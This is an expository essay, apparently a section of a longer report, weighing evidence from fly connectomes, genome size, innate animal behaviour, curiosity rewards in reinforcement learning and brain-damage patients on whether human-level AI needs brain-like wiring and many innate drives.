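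Even together, the wiring and the task didn't fully determine how the neurons behaved. The 50 versions of the model fell into three groups according to how one type of T4 cell responded. In one group these cells responded to upward motion, as they do in real flies, in another to downward motion, and in the third to no particular direction. The groups' average errors on the motion task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, so networks with identical wiring did nearly equally well in different ways. In the team's simulations of other networks, wiring constrained the neurons' activity more tightly when each neuron connected to few others, as in real brains. The model leaves out electrical synapses and neuromodulation, and it covers only one of the many things a fly does with its eyes.

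### Simple units, specific wiring

The two fly models count against the full-detail view's claim about cells. If neurons needed their full chemistry to do anything useful, a simulated brain made of identical threshold units shouldn't have been able to predict which neurons make a fly eat. The evidence is weaker for human brains. Lappalainen and colleagues could treat most neurons as single points partly because many neurons in the fly's visual system are small. The rat cell that took a seven-layer network to imitate is much larger, and its NMDA receptors make its branches interact in ways that a single point can't reproduce.

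The same results make the wiring look more important. Shiu's model can't learn, and flies extend the proboscis towards sugar without having to learn it. When the team shuffled the model's connection strengths, the behaviour disappeared from nearly every simulation. This suggests that specific wiring carries the fly's innate behaviour, although a connectome maps an adult brain and doesn't separate what the fly inherited from what it learned.

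The fly's feeding and grooming circuits correspond to the hardwired part of Byrnes's picture of the brain. If human drives also depend on particular connections, an engineer who wants exactly those drives is more likely to have to copy the circuits, which is the difficulty Byrnes described. Nobody can yet write code that would replace the circuits for sympathy, though a few lines could replace the fly's response to sugar.

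But the wiring mattered in these experiments because the researchers wanted to predict what a fly's own neurons do. A machine that only has to detect motion doesn't need a fly's connections, and engineers have built many motion detectors without them. Lappalainen and colleagues themselves note that networks with very different connections can perform the same task. So the fly results are good evidence that a faithful copy needs detailed wiring, but much weaker evidence about whether human-level AI does.

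### The fly that wasn't uploaded

In March 2026, the start-up Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards slices of banana, stops to clean its antennae, and eats. Its chief executive then wrote "We've uploaded a fruit fly", according to *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*.

The company's more modest technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), explains that the Eon Systems team, which includes Philip Shiu, connected existing models together. Taste and touch in a simulated world activate sensory neurons in Shiu's brain model. Every 15 milliseconds, the software reads the activity of a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body, and converts it into instructions such as "turn" or "groom". Separate controllers, which had already learned to imitate a walking fly, then move the legs.

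A real fly has more than a thousand descending neurons. Eon Systems uses a handful, and the team chose by hand how strongly each one affects the body. They also connected Lappalainen's vision model, but call its contribution somewhat "decorative" because it hardly affects the simulated fly's behavior. Eon says the result doesn't prove that structure alone is enough to reproduce everything a fly does.

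The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* is much harsher, even though the foundation promotes whole brain emulation. It argues that the connectome acts only as a switch for routines the body already contains. A body that can balance and walk by itself will turn almost any signal, even random numbers, into something that looks like behaviour. The virtual world may also be so simple that there is only one sensible thing to do at each moment. Carboncopies thinks an emulation should be judged by whether its neurons fire in the same patterns as a living fly's and whether it carries a particular fly's memories.

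These objections hold for walking, which the brain model doesn't generate. They are less convincing for feeding and grooming, because Shiu's team had already tested both circuits against living flies without a virtual body. A useful check would be to scramble the connectome. If the virtual fly still reached the banana and ate it, the real wiring would be contributing very little. Eon's account includes no such test.

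### From flies to mice and people

A mouse's brain has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly's. The largest detailed map of it, which the MICrONS consortium published in 2025, covers about a cubic millimetre of visual cortex. The team had also recorded many of those neurons while the mouse watched videos. Zanichelli and colleagues consider the shortage of data on structure and activity from the same animal one of the main limits on current models. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report* (2025), a mouse's brain has a volume of 420 to 460 cubic millimetres, with roughly 500 million synapses per cubic millimetre. More than 99 per cent of the brain therefore remains to be mapped in this detail.

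| Animal | Neurons | Map at the level of synapses |
|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | About 300 | Complete |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Several brains imaged, with checking under way |
| Adult fruit fly | About 140,000 | Several complete |
| Mouse | About 70 million | About a cubic millimetre |
| Human | About 86 billion | About a cubic millimetre |

Mapping the brain's wiring has become much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that each neuron in the original worm connectome cost $16,500, compared with about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. Mammals are harder because their neurons are large and tangled, and people have to correct the software's mistakes. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust that a whole mouse brain would cost $200 to $300 million to image and another $7 to $21 billion to check, or roughly $100 to $300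 per neuron. To map a human brain for $100 billion, researchers would have to cut the cost to a little over a dollar per neuron. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* projects a cost of about a dollar by 2030, though the fall in average cost across small animals may not carry over to human tissue.

Researchers would still have to turn a map into something that functions. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* treats this as a separate step from scanning, and the worm shows how long it can take. Computers are no longer the main obstacle. Teams have run simulations approaching the size of a human brain on large clusters of graphics chips, but with very simplified neurons and without any person's actual wiring. Recording is a bigger problem, since no one has captured every spike from more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. Zanichelli and colleagues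 estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates that a human emulation is a few decades away.

Zanichelli and colleagues want researchers to start by modelling worms, zebrafish larvae and flies in as much detail as possible, then find out by experiment which details a faithful emulation needs. Once a model closely matched the living animal, they could remove one feature at a time, such as neuropeptides or the shapes of dendrites, and see what stopped working. If all three models still behaved like the animals without a feature, it would be hard to argue that human-level AI needs it. If the behaviour collapsed, the feature might be essential to intelligence, or only to a brain that had evolved to rely on it. To find out which, researchers would have to retrain the model without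 the feature and see whether it could relearn the behaviour.

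## How much of the brain is specified before learning?

A fly doesn't have to learn to extend its proboscis towards sugar, so its genes must contain the information needed to build the circuit for doing so. If human genes specify most of the brain in this way, a machine that learns from scratch would lack much of what people are born with. But if they specify little, a short list of learning rules and drives might be enough for human-level AI.

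### A list that doesn't fit

DNA has four letters, so each position in the genome holds 2 bits of information. The human genome has about 3.1 billion positions:

3.1 billion × 2 bits = 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes

Suppose the genome contained a list of every synapse, sorted by the neuron it starts from. Each entry would have to name the neuron at the other end, and it takes about 36 bits to pick one neuron out of 86 billion. For a hundred trillion synapses:

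100 trillion × 36 bits = 3.6 million billion bits

A list of the brain's synaptic connections would be nearly 600,000 times as long as the genome, and it still wouldn't include each synapse's strength. In *A critique of pure learning*, Zador (2019) did almost the same calculation and put the gap at a factor of a million or more, although his numbers give slightly less. If the brain has ten times as many synapses, as some estimates suggest, the list would be ten times as long.

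A worm's genome is large enough to list every connection in its nervous system. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, calculate that a table of every possible connection among the worm's 302 neurons would take at most about 90,000 bits, while its genome holds about 200 million. The human genome is only about 30 times as long as the worm's, but a human brain has nearly 300 million times as many neurons. The human genome is therefore too small for such a table and has to encode wiring rules instead. The rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" could wire a grid of any size, but a brain wired that way couldn't do much. Learning and chance have to determine whatever wiring the rules leave open, and this calculation doesn't show how much that is.

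### Kurzweil against Myers

Ray Kurzweil used the size of the genome to argue that the brain's design is fairly simple. The biologist PZ Myers quotes his calculation in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*. The genome is about 800 million bytes, which would compress to about 50 million without its repetitions. About half of that concerns the brain, leaving 25 million bytes, or a million lines of code. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, Kurzweil puts the total at 23 million bytes, which he says is smaller than Microsoft Word.

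Myers replied that the genome doesn't contain the brain's design. It holds instructions for making molecules and conditions for when to make them, and the brain forms as billions of cells respond to each other and to their surroundings. His example was RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids that Kurzweil's method would reduce to about 12 bytes. Nobody could work out what RHEB does from those 12 bytes, because its function depends on the other proteins it interacts with, and biologists had to discover those interactions by experiment.

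Kurzweil answered that he had never proposed to work out the brain from its genome and had only wanted to show that its design doesn't need trillions of lines of code. Myers rejected this weaker claim too, in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain* (2010). He argued that when a process keeps adding information, the amount it starts with doesn't limit the complexity of the result, just as the number of transistors in an Intel chip doesn't show that Microsoft Word is simple.

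Unlike the information in Word, which came from programmers, a brain's extra information comes partly from experience and partly from chance. A machine that learns can also get information from experience. As for chance, *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability* (2024) starts from the fact that one genome can produce many different connectomes. Myers himself says that each of the cortex's main neurons is as unique as a snowflake. But nearly everyone grows up intelligent despite these differences, so a machine shouldn't need any particular set of them unless it has to be a copy of a particular person, such as Kurzweil.

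Myers has a better case about the chemistry. The genome can be short because the cells that read it already behave in the right way, just as a bread recipe can be short because flour, yeast and ovens do. To reproduce what the genome produces, a programmer would have to simulate those cells, or work out what the finished circuits do and write that directly. Either could take far more than a million lines. So Kurzweil's figure is reasonable as a rough limit on what evolution stored in the genes, but it is a poor estimate of how much code engineers would have to write.

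*The Genomic Code* (2024) describes the genome as a compressed model of the organism, which evolution encoded over many generations and each embryo decodes as it grows. This view combines Kurzweil's idea of compression with Myers's point that the code is useless without a body to read it.

### Thirty Bibles

Michael Nielsen makes a more careful estimate in *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to his online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*. He starts from a 2007 comparison that found people and chimpanzees differ at roughly 125 million DNA positions, which amounts to 250 million bits at 2 bits each. He assumes for the sake of argument that half of those bits concern the brain. English text carries about one bit per letter, so 125 million bits would fill about 25 million words, or thirty King James Bibles. He says that perhaps no single person could understand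 all that, but a group of specialists might.

Those 125 million bits describe how to turn a chimpanzee's brain into a person's, but engineers don't have a chimpanzee's brain to start from. If half of the whole genome concerned the brain, they would need 3.1 billion bits, about 25 times as many. Nielsen accepts that the key to intelligence might be in what the two species share, but guesses that the most interesting principles are in the difference. His 125 million figure could also be much too high, because many differences between the genomes probably have no effect on the brain.

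A short design can still be very hard to find. A string of 100 bits takes up no more space than a dozen letters, but there are about 10³⁰ such strings, and trying a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years. Researchers can use theory to narrow their search, and many different designs might work. How long they take depends on how good their theories are and on whether a nearly correct design works better than a wrong one. The length of the genome doesn't indicate either. Evolution could also build on small improvements, yet Zador estimates that it tested countless quadrillions of animals over hundreds of millions of years.

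Nielsen doubts that anyone will find a program for intelligence that is a thousand lines or shorter. He recommends looking for simple principles anyway, because optimists try more things. This is good advice for a researcher, but not evidence that the principles are simple. He ends with the mathematician Jack Schwartz, who said at a debate in the 1980s that some of the developments in AI might be a hundred Nobel prizes away.

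### Ferrets that saw with the hearing cortex

Experiments on rewired ferrets are the best-known evidence that the cortex is a general learner. *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness* describes the surgery. In a newborn ferret, the surgeon damages the superior colliculus, where many fibres from the eyes normally end, and cuts the fibres that carry sound signals to the auditory thalamus, the relay station for hearing. Fibres from the eyes then grow into the auditory thalamus, which passes their signals to the auditory cortex.

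Neurons there came to respond to lines at particular angles and to movement in particular directions, as neurons in the visual cortex do, according to *Connectivity-based structural and functional parcellation of the human cortex*. Nielsen adds that these neurons formed a map of the angles, messier than the normal one but clearly similar.

Mriganka Sur's team also tested whether the ferrets could use these signals. *Against cortical reorganisation* explains that the team trained the ferrets to respond differently to lights and sounds. The ferrets still recognised light as light when they had to rely mostly on the rewired route. They lost this ability when the team destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, so it depended on that region.

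However, *Against cortical reorganisation* points out that detecting a light is much easier than telling the angle of a line. The auditory cortex may just have applied its usual signal detection to a new input. The ferrets' sight was also worse than normal, as *Multiple Routes to Animal Consciousness* notes. And since the experiment swapped the input of one sensory area for that of another, it can't reveal innate structure that the two areas share. For example, if an expectation that the world contains separate objects were built into every part of the cortex, these ferrets would have had it before and after the surgery.

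Anatomy gives some further support to the idea of a general learner. Zador says the wiring of the visual and auditory cortex is quite similar, and neuroscientists have long speculated that the whole cortex repeats one basic circuit. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky instead emphasised the brain's hundreds of different regions, and thought intelligence came from their diversity, not from any single trick. Nielsen replies that different regions could still follow the same principles, much as planets and comets move differently under the same gravity. That is possible, but the similar wiring is better evidence for shared principles than the analogy.

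### What newborns can already do

Zador argues that much animal behavior is innate, which is nearly the opposite of Cannell's view that animals learn all their significant mental abilities. He points out that colts can walk within hours of birth and that spiders are born ready to hunt. *Complex computation from developmental priors* adds the example of turtles, which head for the sea as soon as they hatch. Zador's best example is an experiment on deer mice. Closely related species dig burrows of very different length and complexity, and young mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents.

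He thinks natural selection explains this. Suppose one species performs at 98 per cent of its adult ability at birth, while a competitor starts at 50 per cent and needs a month to catch up. If the two are otherwise equal, more of the first species will survive that month, and it will outcompete the second. Learning is an advantage when the world changes too fast for evolution to keep up. For example, an animal can be born with a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the fruit is this year.

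Innate skills of this kind don't refute the learner-plus-drives view, because the instructions for a burrow could be in Byrnes's steering subsystem, which is full of hardwired behaviour. Innate structure inside the parts of the brain that learn would be a bigger problem. Zador describes some in the hippocampus, where certain neurons become active only when a rat is in a particular place. Together these neurons form a map, which appears the first time a rat pup explores outside its nest, although its contents depend on where the pup goes. Zador calls the innate part a scaffolding for learning. Byrnes could accept this as part of the learner's layout, but then the layout may include a good deal of information about the world, such as the fact that it contains places.

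Elizabeth Spelke, a Harvard psychologist, argues that babies also start with "core knowledge" of objects, other people's actions, number and space. Much of the evidence comes from how long babies look at things, because they tend to look longer at what they didn't expect. In an experiment that Philip Kellman and Spelke published in 1983, four-month-olds watched a rod move back and forth behind a block that hid its middle. Afterwards they looked longer at two short rods with a gap between them than at one unbroken rod, as if they had assumed the visible ends were parts of one rod. But they could have learned this in their first four months, and later studies of newborns had mixed results.

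The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus applies this kind of argument to AI. In *The Birth of the Mind* (2004), he argued that a small number of genes can specify a complex mind because the body reuses them in many combinations, as a program reuses its subroutines. *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) pointed out that AlphaZero, which supposedly learned Go from nothing, had a built-in method for searching possible moves. Marcus wants designers to build in more, including ways to represent objects, places and causes.

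None of these is a drive, since knowing what an object is doesn't make anything rewarding. If Marcus is right, a machine with perfect drives and a powerful learning rule could still lack something important. Language models are evidence against this for machines, because they can reason about objects and causes even though their designers built in very little about either. His claim has held up better for children, who learn from far less data than the models needed.

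### Squeezing a network through a small genome

Zador calls the mismatch between a small genome and a large brain the "genomic bottleneck". He suspects it is useful, because a genome that can't store every detail has to store general patterns, which are more likely to work in new situations. He points out that the marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times as long as ours, so a longer human genome could have evolved.

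His group tested the idea on artificial networks. Shuvaev and colleagues gave every unit in a large network a label made of ones and zeros, a little like the molecules on the surface of a real neuron. A much smaller network served as the genome. It received the labels of two units and produced the strength of the connection between them. The two networks developed together:

1. The researchers trained the large network briefly on a task, such as recognising handwritten digits.
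2. They trained the small network to predict the large network's connection strengths from the labels.
3. They replaced the large network's connections with these predictions.
4. They went back to the start, 500 times in the case of the digits.

They then measured how well a large network performed when it had just been built from the small one and had no training of its own:

| Task | Compression | Correct before training | Correct after ordinary full training |
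|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322 times | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038 times | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs of ten kinds of thing | 92 times | 76% | 89% |

The digit network did no better than chance (10 per cent) when its connections were shuffled. A network that played the video game BeamRider still performed excellently after about 3,500-fold compression.

The small genome made these networks perform better before training, but mostly didn't make them learn faster. A network that could recognise digits before training was slightly slower than a blank one to learn to recognise clothes, as though it had to unlearn the digits first. Compression helped more when the networks had to make a simulated cheetah run. Ordinary networks often learned to make it tumble or slide along on its back, while the compressed ones made it run normally and adapted faster when the researchers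 increased gravity by half. This fits Zador's idea that a bottleneck favours general solutions, but the result with clothes shows that it doesn't always do so. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) has since reported similar compression without loss of performance in recurrent networks, whose connections form loops.

Fitting a full list of the brain's wiring into the genome would take about 170 times more compression than the best of these results. However, genes don't have to specify a finished adult brain, because experience shapes part of it. The networks were also easy to compress, since engineers can usually delete 90 per cent of a network's connections with little loss. And the method isn't how evolution works, as Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge, because what each large network learned went back into its genome, whereas what an animal learns doesn't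 change the genes it passes on. The experiment shows that a small genome can hold a skill, but not how long evolution, or an engineer without a trained network to copy, would take to find such a genome.

It also weakens a common argument for the blank learner, that the genome is too small to contain much knowledge. The small network that produced 94 per cent accuracy had 1,973 adjustable numbers. At four bytes each, they take up about 8 kilobytes, so the genome's 775 megabytes would have room for nearly 100,000 such networks. Even if only one per cent of the genome were available, about a thousand would fit. Real skills may take more space, but a small genome could still encode a lot of innate ability.

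Zador goes further and concludes that only a machine with a brain-like structure could match human abilities. He compares AI to a plane, which is faster than a bird but can't dive into the water to catch a fish. When he wrote this in 2019, artificial networks couldn't approach a four-year-old in language or reasoning. They have since far surpassed that level with very little brain-like wiring, so his conclusion about machines now looks much weaker than his account of animals.

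### Where the different kinds of neuron are

In 2023, several teams published atlases of the whole mouse brain that sort neurons by which genes are active in them. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) reviews the results. The atlases contain thousands of types, with the greatest variety in the brainstem, the hypothalamus and some other deep structures. Neuroscientists used to expect the greatest variety in the cortex, and one estimate put the number of types there at up to a thousand. The atlases show that the areas of the cortex mostly repeat the same types with modest local changes, and the same is true within the cerebellum and the striatum.

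Chen and Macosko interpret this as Byrnes's division between learning and steering. Evolution can make a learner more powerful by adding copies of the same parts, which may be how the human cortex grew so quickly after our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. An innate behaviour needs its own parts. Swallowing, for example, involves dozens of muscles in the right order, and the circuit controlling them must account for breathing to keep food out of the airway. Researchers have produced thirst, itch and nausea in rodents by stimulating particular groups of cells in these deep regions.

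The artificial genomes suggest why variety among neurons and innate wiring might occur together. They could specify a connection in the small network only because the units at each end had different labels. If a thousand neurons carry the same molecules, the genes cannot easily give one of them a distinct role.

This is decent support for the learner-plus-drives picture of the brain, though it isn't independent of Byrnes, whom Chen and Macosko thank for the idea of the two subsystems. Their paper is a preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed. The pattern in the atlases could also have other causes. Two neurons that do similar work may use different genes because they developed in different parts of the embryo. And the cortex could have few cell types but still contain innate structure that a count of cell types would miss. For example, molecules whose concentration changes gradually across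 a region can mark a neuron's position, which might be enough to guide its connections.

### How few is a few?

People who say that a machine needs only a few drives could mean that the brain has only a few, or that it has many and a machine can do without most of them. The atlases make the first claim harder to defend. Chen and Macosko mention aversions to pain, hunger, thirst, itch, nausea, bitter tastes, loneliness and embarrassment, and say that innate pleasures are just as varied. Those eight aversions are only examples, so a full list of aversions and pleasures would probably be longer than LeCun's list of about a dozen drives.

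But the number of cell types isn't the number of drives. Many of these neurons control breathing, swallowing or body temperature, and a machine without lungs or a throat can do without them. A single drive may also use several types of neuron. Nobody has yet sorted the thousands of types into those that produce motives and those that only run the body, so the atlases don't show whether people have thirty drives or three hundred.

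This is compatible with Byrnes's version of the view, because he always expected the steering subsystem to be complicated and thinks that intelligence requires only a small part of it. Chen and Macosko worry more about values, and suggest that AI systems may be hard to align with human wishes partly because developers train them on objectives far simpler than an animal's many competing drives. Complexity alone wouldn't solve that problem, since a wolf's drives are also complex but don't align it with human wishes. Still, a developer who gives a machine a dozen drives leaves out most of what evolved in animals, and counting cell types can't establish which omissions are safe.

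## Does intelligence depend on having drives?

Leaving out most human drives may make a machine less trustworthy, but not necessarily less intelligent. In *What If They Need To Suffer?*, the philosopher Metzinger (2015) writes that people are "smart because we hurt" and because we can feel regret. He asks whether good AI would also need fragile hardware and an insecure environment, but he offers no experiment. On his account, suffering requires consciousness and a sense that the bad state is one's own, while a reward function can penalize a machine just by lowering a number. So even if pain made our ancestors clever, a machine might get the same benefit from the number alone.

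The claim that intelligence depends on drives can mean at least three things. A learner may need drives to start learning, before it knows what is worth exploring. It may need them to act when nobody tells it what to do. Or it may need them to learn from other people, because a child who ignored them would miss most of what they know. Each claim has different evidence and involves different drives.

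### Before the first reward

Montezuma's Revenge, a video game from the 1980s, became a standard test of whether a machine can learn when rewards are rare. The player earns the first points by picking up a key, which takes a long series of climbs and jumps past a rolling skull. An agent that presses buttons at random almost never reaches the key. In 2015, DeepMind's DQN, a program that learned dozens of Atari games from the screen and the score, beat a human tester at many of them but scored zero at this one.

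The rule for learning from reward explains the score of zero. An agent learns from the difference between the reward it expects and the reward it receives. If it expects no reward and receives none, it has no error to correct, so it learns nothing however long it plays.

In 2016, Marc Bellemare and colleagues at DeepMind gave such an agent a second reward for seeing something new. In simplified form:

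reward = points in the game + b / √(number of times the agent has seen a similar screen)

Here b is a small constant. The hundredth time the agent sees a screen, it earns a tenth of the bonus it earned the first time, so the reward for staying shrinks and the agent moves on. After 50 million frames of play, the agent with the bonus had visited 15 rooms, while the same agent without it had visited two.

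Yuri Burda and colleagues at OpenAI used a different measure of novelty in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018). They took a network with random, fixed connections and trained a second network to predict its response to each screen. The second network predicts well for familiar screens and badly for new ones, so its error can serve as the curiosity reward. Their agent averaged 8,152 points, compared with 2,497 for the same learner without curiosity and 4,753 for an average person. It never earned any points in Pitfall, another hard game, so this curiosity reward is not enough for every hard game.

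The details of the drive matter. A companion study from OpenAI put a television in a maze and let the agent change the channel. An agent rewarded for surprise can always get more reward by changing the channel again, and the television badly slowed its progress through the maze. This is at least a small real example of Byrnes's worry about a machine that studies clouds forever.

Other methods beat Montezuma's Revenge without a curiosity reward. In 2018, Tim Salimans and Richard Chen at OpenAI trained an agent using a single recording of a person playing well. The agent began near the end of the recording, where a reward was only a few moves away, then started from earlier and earlier points as it improved, and it reached 74,500 points. Go-Explore, published in *Nature* in 2021, kept a list of places it had reached, returned to promising ones and explored from there. It also scored far more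 than people do. Go-Explore still favored new places, but through its search procedure rather than its reward.

So a learner with rare rewards and no teacher needs some way to seek out what it hasn't tried. That is good support for counting curiosity as a necessary drive, though a programmer may be able to write it as something other than a drive. A teacher can also make curiosity unnecessary, at least for one game.

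More recent work applies the idea to language models. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Zhao and colleagues had a model invent programming tasks and then try to solve them. The reward for inventing a task was the share of attempts that failed, so a task solved in two attempts out of eight earned 0.75. If every attempt failed, the task earned nothing. This pushes the model towards tasks it can only just do. The trained model did better at programming and mathematics than similar models that had learned from tens of thousands of human-made examples. Dai and colleagues (2025) instead gave a model a bonus for correct answers to which it had assigned a low probability, and gained about three points on a mathematics competition.

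Both models had already learned from human text. Three points is a useful gain, but it is much smaller than the difference between two rooms and fifteen. Curiosity seems to matter most to a learner that knows nothing, as Byrnes predicted when he said designers could probably switch it off later.

### Neurons that played Pong

In 2022, Brett Kagan and colleagues at the Australian company Cortical Labs grew about 800,000 neurons, from mouse embryos or human stem cells, on a grid of electrodes and connected the grid to a simple version of the video game Pong. Pulses at some electrodes represented the ball's position, and activity near others moved the paddle. The cells received a short, regular burst of pulses when the paddle hit the ball and four seconds of random pulses when it missed.

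With this feedback, the cultures' rallies were longer in minutes 6 to 20 of each session than in the first five minutes. The cultures didn't improve in the same way when silence replaced the feedback, or when the game carried on after a miss.

Kagan and colleagues explained this with the free energy principle, a theory that living systems act to make what they sense more predictable. Random pulses are unpredictable, so the cells would tend to settle into activity that avoids them. If that is right, neurons in general could have a very basic drive without needing a special circuit. A more mundane possibility is that random stimulation disrupts the activity patterns that come before a miss, while those that come before a hit survive. Control of the paddle would then improve without the cells preferring anything.

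The paper's title says that the neurons "exhibit sentience". In 2023, a group of neuroscientists led by Fuat Balcı objected in the same journal to that word and to the claim of intelligence. The cultures also improved only slightly. They remained poor players and seemed to start over in each new session.

Kagan's team filled the role of a hypothalamus when they decided that a miss would bring noise, though the experiment is sometimes described as learning without drives because a dish doesn't have one. Cells that got no such signal didn't get better at the game, so the result fits the view that a learner needs some kind of signal to steer it. The result is very little evidence of how rich that signal has to be.

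### People who act only when prompted

Scientific American's *Drowning Mr. M* describes a man who stopped swimming and came within seconds of drowning. He later told his family, "I just didn't want to swim anymore." The Paris neurologist Dominique Laplane first described behaviour like this in 1981.

Auto-activation deficit usually follows damage on both sides of the brain to the basal ganglia, structures beneath the cortex that help to select and start actions. *Auto-Activation Deficit* (Laplane and Dubois, 2001) describes patients who rarely begin to think, act or feel anything on their own, but who can respond normally when someone stimulates them. They typically say that their minds are empty the rest of the time. Laplane, Levasseur and colleagues reported eight patients who had lost their drive but kept their intellectual abilities, although some also developed elaborate compulsive habits.

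One experiment looked for the point where the process breaks down. *Disconnecting force from money* compared 13 of these patients with 13 people who had Parkinson's disease and weren't taking medication for it. Everyone squeezed a handgrip under two sets of rules:

| | When told how hard to squeeze | When a harder squeeze won more of the money on offer |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with auto-activation deficit | Squeezed as instructed, like the other group | Squeezed no harder for larger sums |
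| Patients with Parkinson's disease | Squeezed as instructed | Squeezed harder for larger sums |

The researchers also measured skin conductance, which rises slightly when something excites a person. It responded to the money in the same way in both groups. So the patients could squeeze, and at some level they registered what the money was worth, but its value didn't affect how hard they tried.

This is strong evidence that being able to do a task and being motivated to do it depend on partly separate mechanisms. It is weaker evidence about innate drives, because the patients' reaction to money seems to have been intact. They had lost the connection from that reaction to their behaviour. A machine with an excellent reward function could still do nothing if its designers got this connection wrong.

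The condition is messier than the short descriptions suggest. *Sleep and dream mentations in auto-activation deficit* (Leu-Semenescu, Uguccioni and colleagues, 2013) describes the loss of self-driven behaviour as only partially reversible. *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation* reports that many patients, though not all, also have trouble with planning and control. It also describes one patient whose thinking and motivation recovered separately. Laplane and colleagues scanned seven of their eight patients and found low activity in the prefrontal cortex as well. Most people with damage in this region never develop the problem. According to *The behavioural and motor consequences of focal lesions of the basal ganglia*, a marked loss of initiative appeared in 28 per cent of cases with damage to the caudate nucleus, part of the striatum, and in 10 per cent of those with damage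 to a neighbouring group of structures.

All of these people had also grown up with working brains. Someone who learned arithmetic at seven and was injured at fifty can still add when asked, but we can't infer from this whether a child with the same injury would ever learn arithmetic.

A machine's lack of initiative may be easy to fix. A relative has to keep prompting a patient who lacks initiative, but a program can ask a model "what needs doing next?" every second. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because the model still has to give a sensible answer. Much capable work consists of noticing things nobody asked about, such as a deadline that a colleague has missed or a result that looks too good.

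### Damasio's patients

Another group of patients are, roughly, bad at deciding what needs doing next. In 1985, Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described a man they called EVR. When he was 35, surgeons had removed a tumour from behind his forehead, along with much of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. His IQ afterwards was well above average, but he lost one job after another, went bankrupt in a business that people had warned him about, and divorced twice.

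Damasio proposed that such patients can no longer use feelings to guide their choices. When an experience turns out well or badly, the brain links the situation to the bodily reaction that came with it, and a similar situation later brings the reaction back as a kind of gut feeling. He called these reactions somatic markers. *Unconscious knowledge*, a survey of the subject, explains that when this happens, the brain usually bypasses the body and reproduces only the feeling's effect. So the theory doesn't imply that a machine would need bodily reactions such as a racing heart or sweating palms.

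Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues designed a card game in 1994 to bring the problem into the laboratory. As *Brain Neural Underpinnings of Interoception and Decision-Making in Alzheimer's Disease* describes it, players start with $2,000 and take 100 cards from four decks, in any order, trying to make as much as they can. They don't know what the decks contain:

| Deck | Win on every card | Penalties in each ten cards | Result after ten cards |
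|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, from $150 to $350 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five of $50 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | +$250 |

Healthy players gradually moved to decks C and D, while patients with ventromedial damage kept preferring A and B. *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task* adds that the patients' skin reacted to wins and losses when they happened, but never developed the reaction healthy people begin to show just before reaching for a bad deck.

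In a 1997 version with ten healthy people and six patients, the researchers repeatedly stopped the game to ask players what they thought was going on. Three of the patients worked out which decks were bad but still chose badly, while three of the healthy players chose well without ever working it out. If this result holds up, knowing the right answer isn't enough to make a person act on it.

The numbers are tiny, and the game has serious problems. Tiago Maia and James McClelland (2004) asked more detailed questions and found that healthy players usually knew which decks were better by the time they were choosing well, so they may not have needed a hunch. Deck C is another problem, because players could prefer it without thinking about the long run. *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* gives the original sequence of cards, in which each $50 penalty comes with a $50 win,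 so a player who sticks to C never loses money on any card.

The most damaging criticism concerns the order of the cards. The first penalty comes on the third card in deck A and the ninth in deck B, so both decks look excellent at first. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah (2005) rearranged the decks so that the losses showed up early, and patients with ventromedial damage did about as well as healthy people. With the original order, the patients may have had trouble giving up a first impression.

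Bechara's team had tried its own variation, reversing the game so that punishment came at once and reward came later. *Decision making in frontotemporal dementia* explains that this was meant to test whether the patients were too sensitive to reward, not sensitive enough to punishment, or indifferent to the future. The patients still chose the bad decks, which the team took as a sign of indifference to the future. But the good decks in this version look bad at first, so a patient who couldn't revise a first impression would also fail.

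EVR's brain damage didn't affect his test scores, but it ruined his judgement and his finances. Later patients have shown the same combination of normal scores and poor judgement. His innate drives probably still worked, since patients like him react normally to a win or a loss. In LeCun's terms, the intrinsic cost still worked, but the critic, which learns to predict that cost, did not. The case therefore supports giving a machine a reliable way to judge in advance how plans will turn out, but it doesn't show which drives those judgements should rest on.

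### The argument from sociopaths

None of these patients had lost only their social drives, which would be the hardest drives to copy. Byrnes offers high-functioning sociopaths as people who have. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, he argues that they understand the world, themselves, language, mathematics and technology, and can carry out elaborate plans. A machine that could do all this would count as generally intelligent. Sociopaths can even answer questions about honour and justice correctly, though the answers don't move them. Byrnes also cites people with autism, people with schizophrenia, and SM, a woman with no amygdala who mostly lacks negative social emotions. These people have very different social drives, but intelligence is common to them all.

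He concludes that no part of the social instincts is likely to be essential for intelligence, and he isn't sure they even help. He guesses that people with typical social instincts are slightly underrepresented among the most brilliant scientists. In a talk to the research group EleutherAI, he said that a brain-like AI without compassion would be strictly easier to build than one with it, because somebody has to add the compassion.

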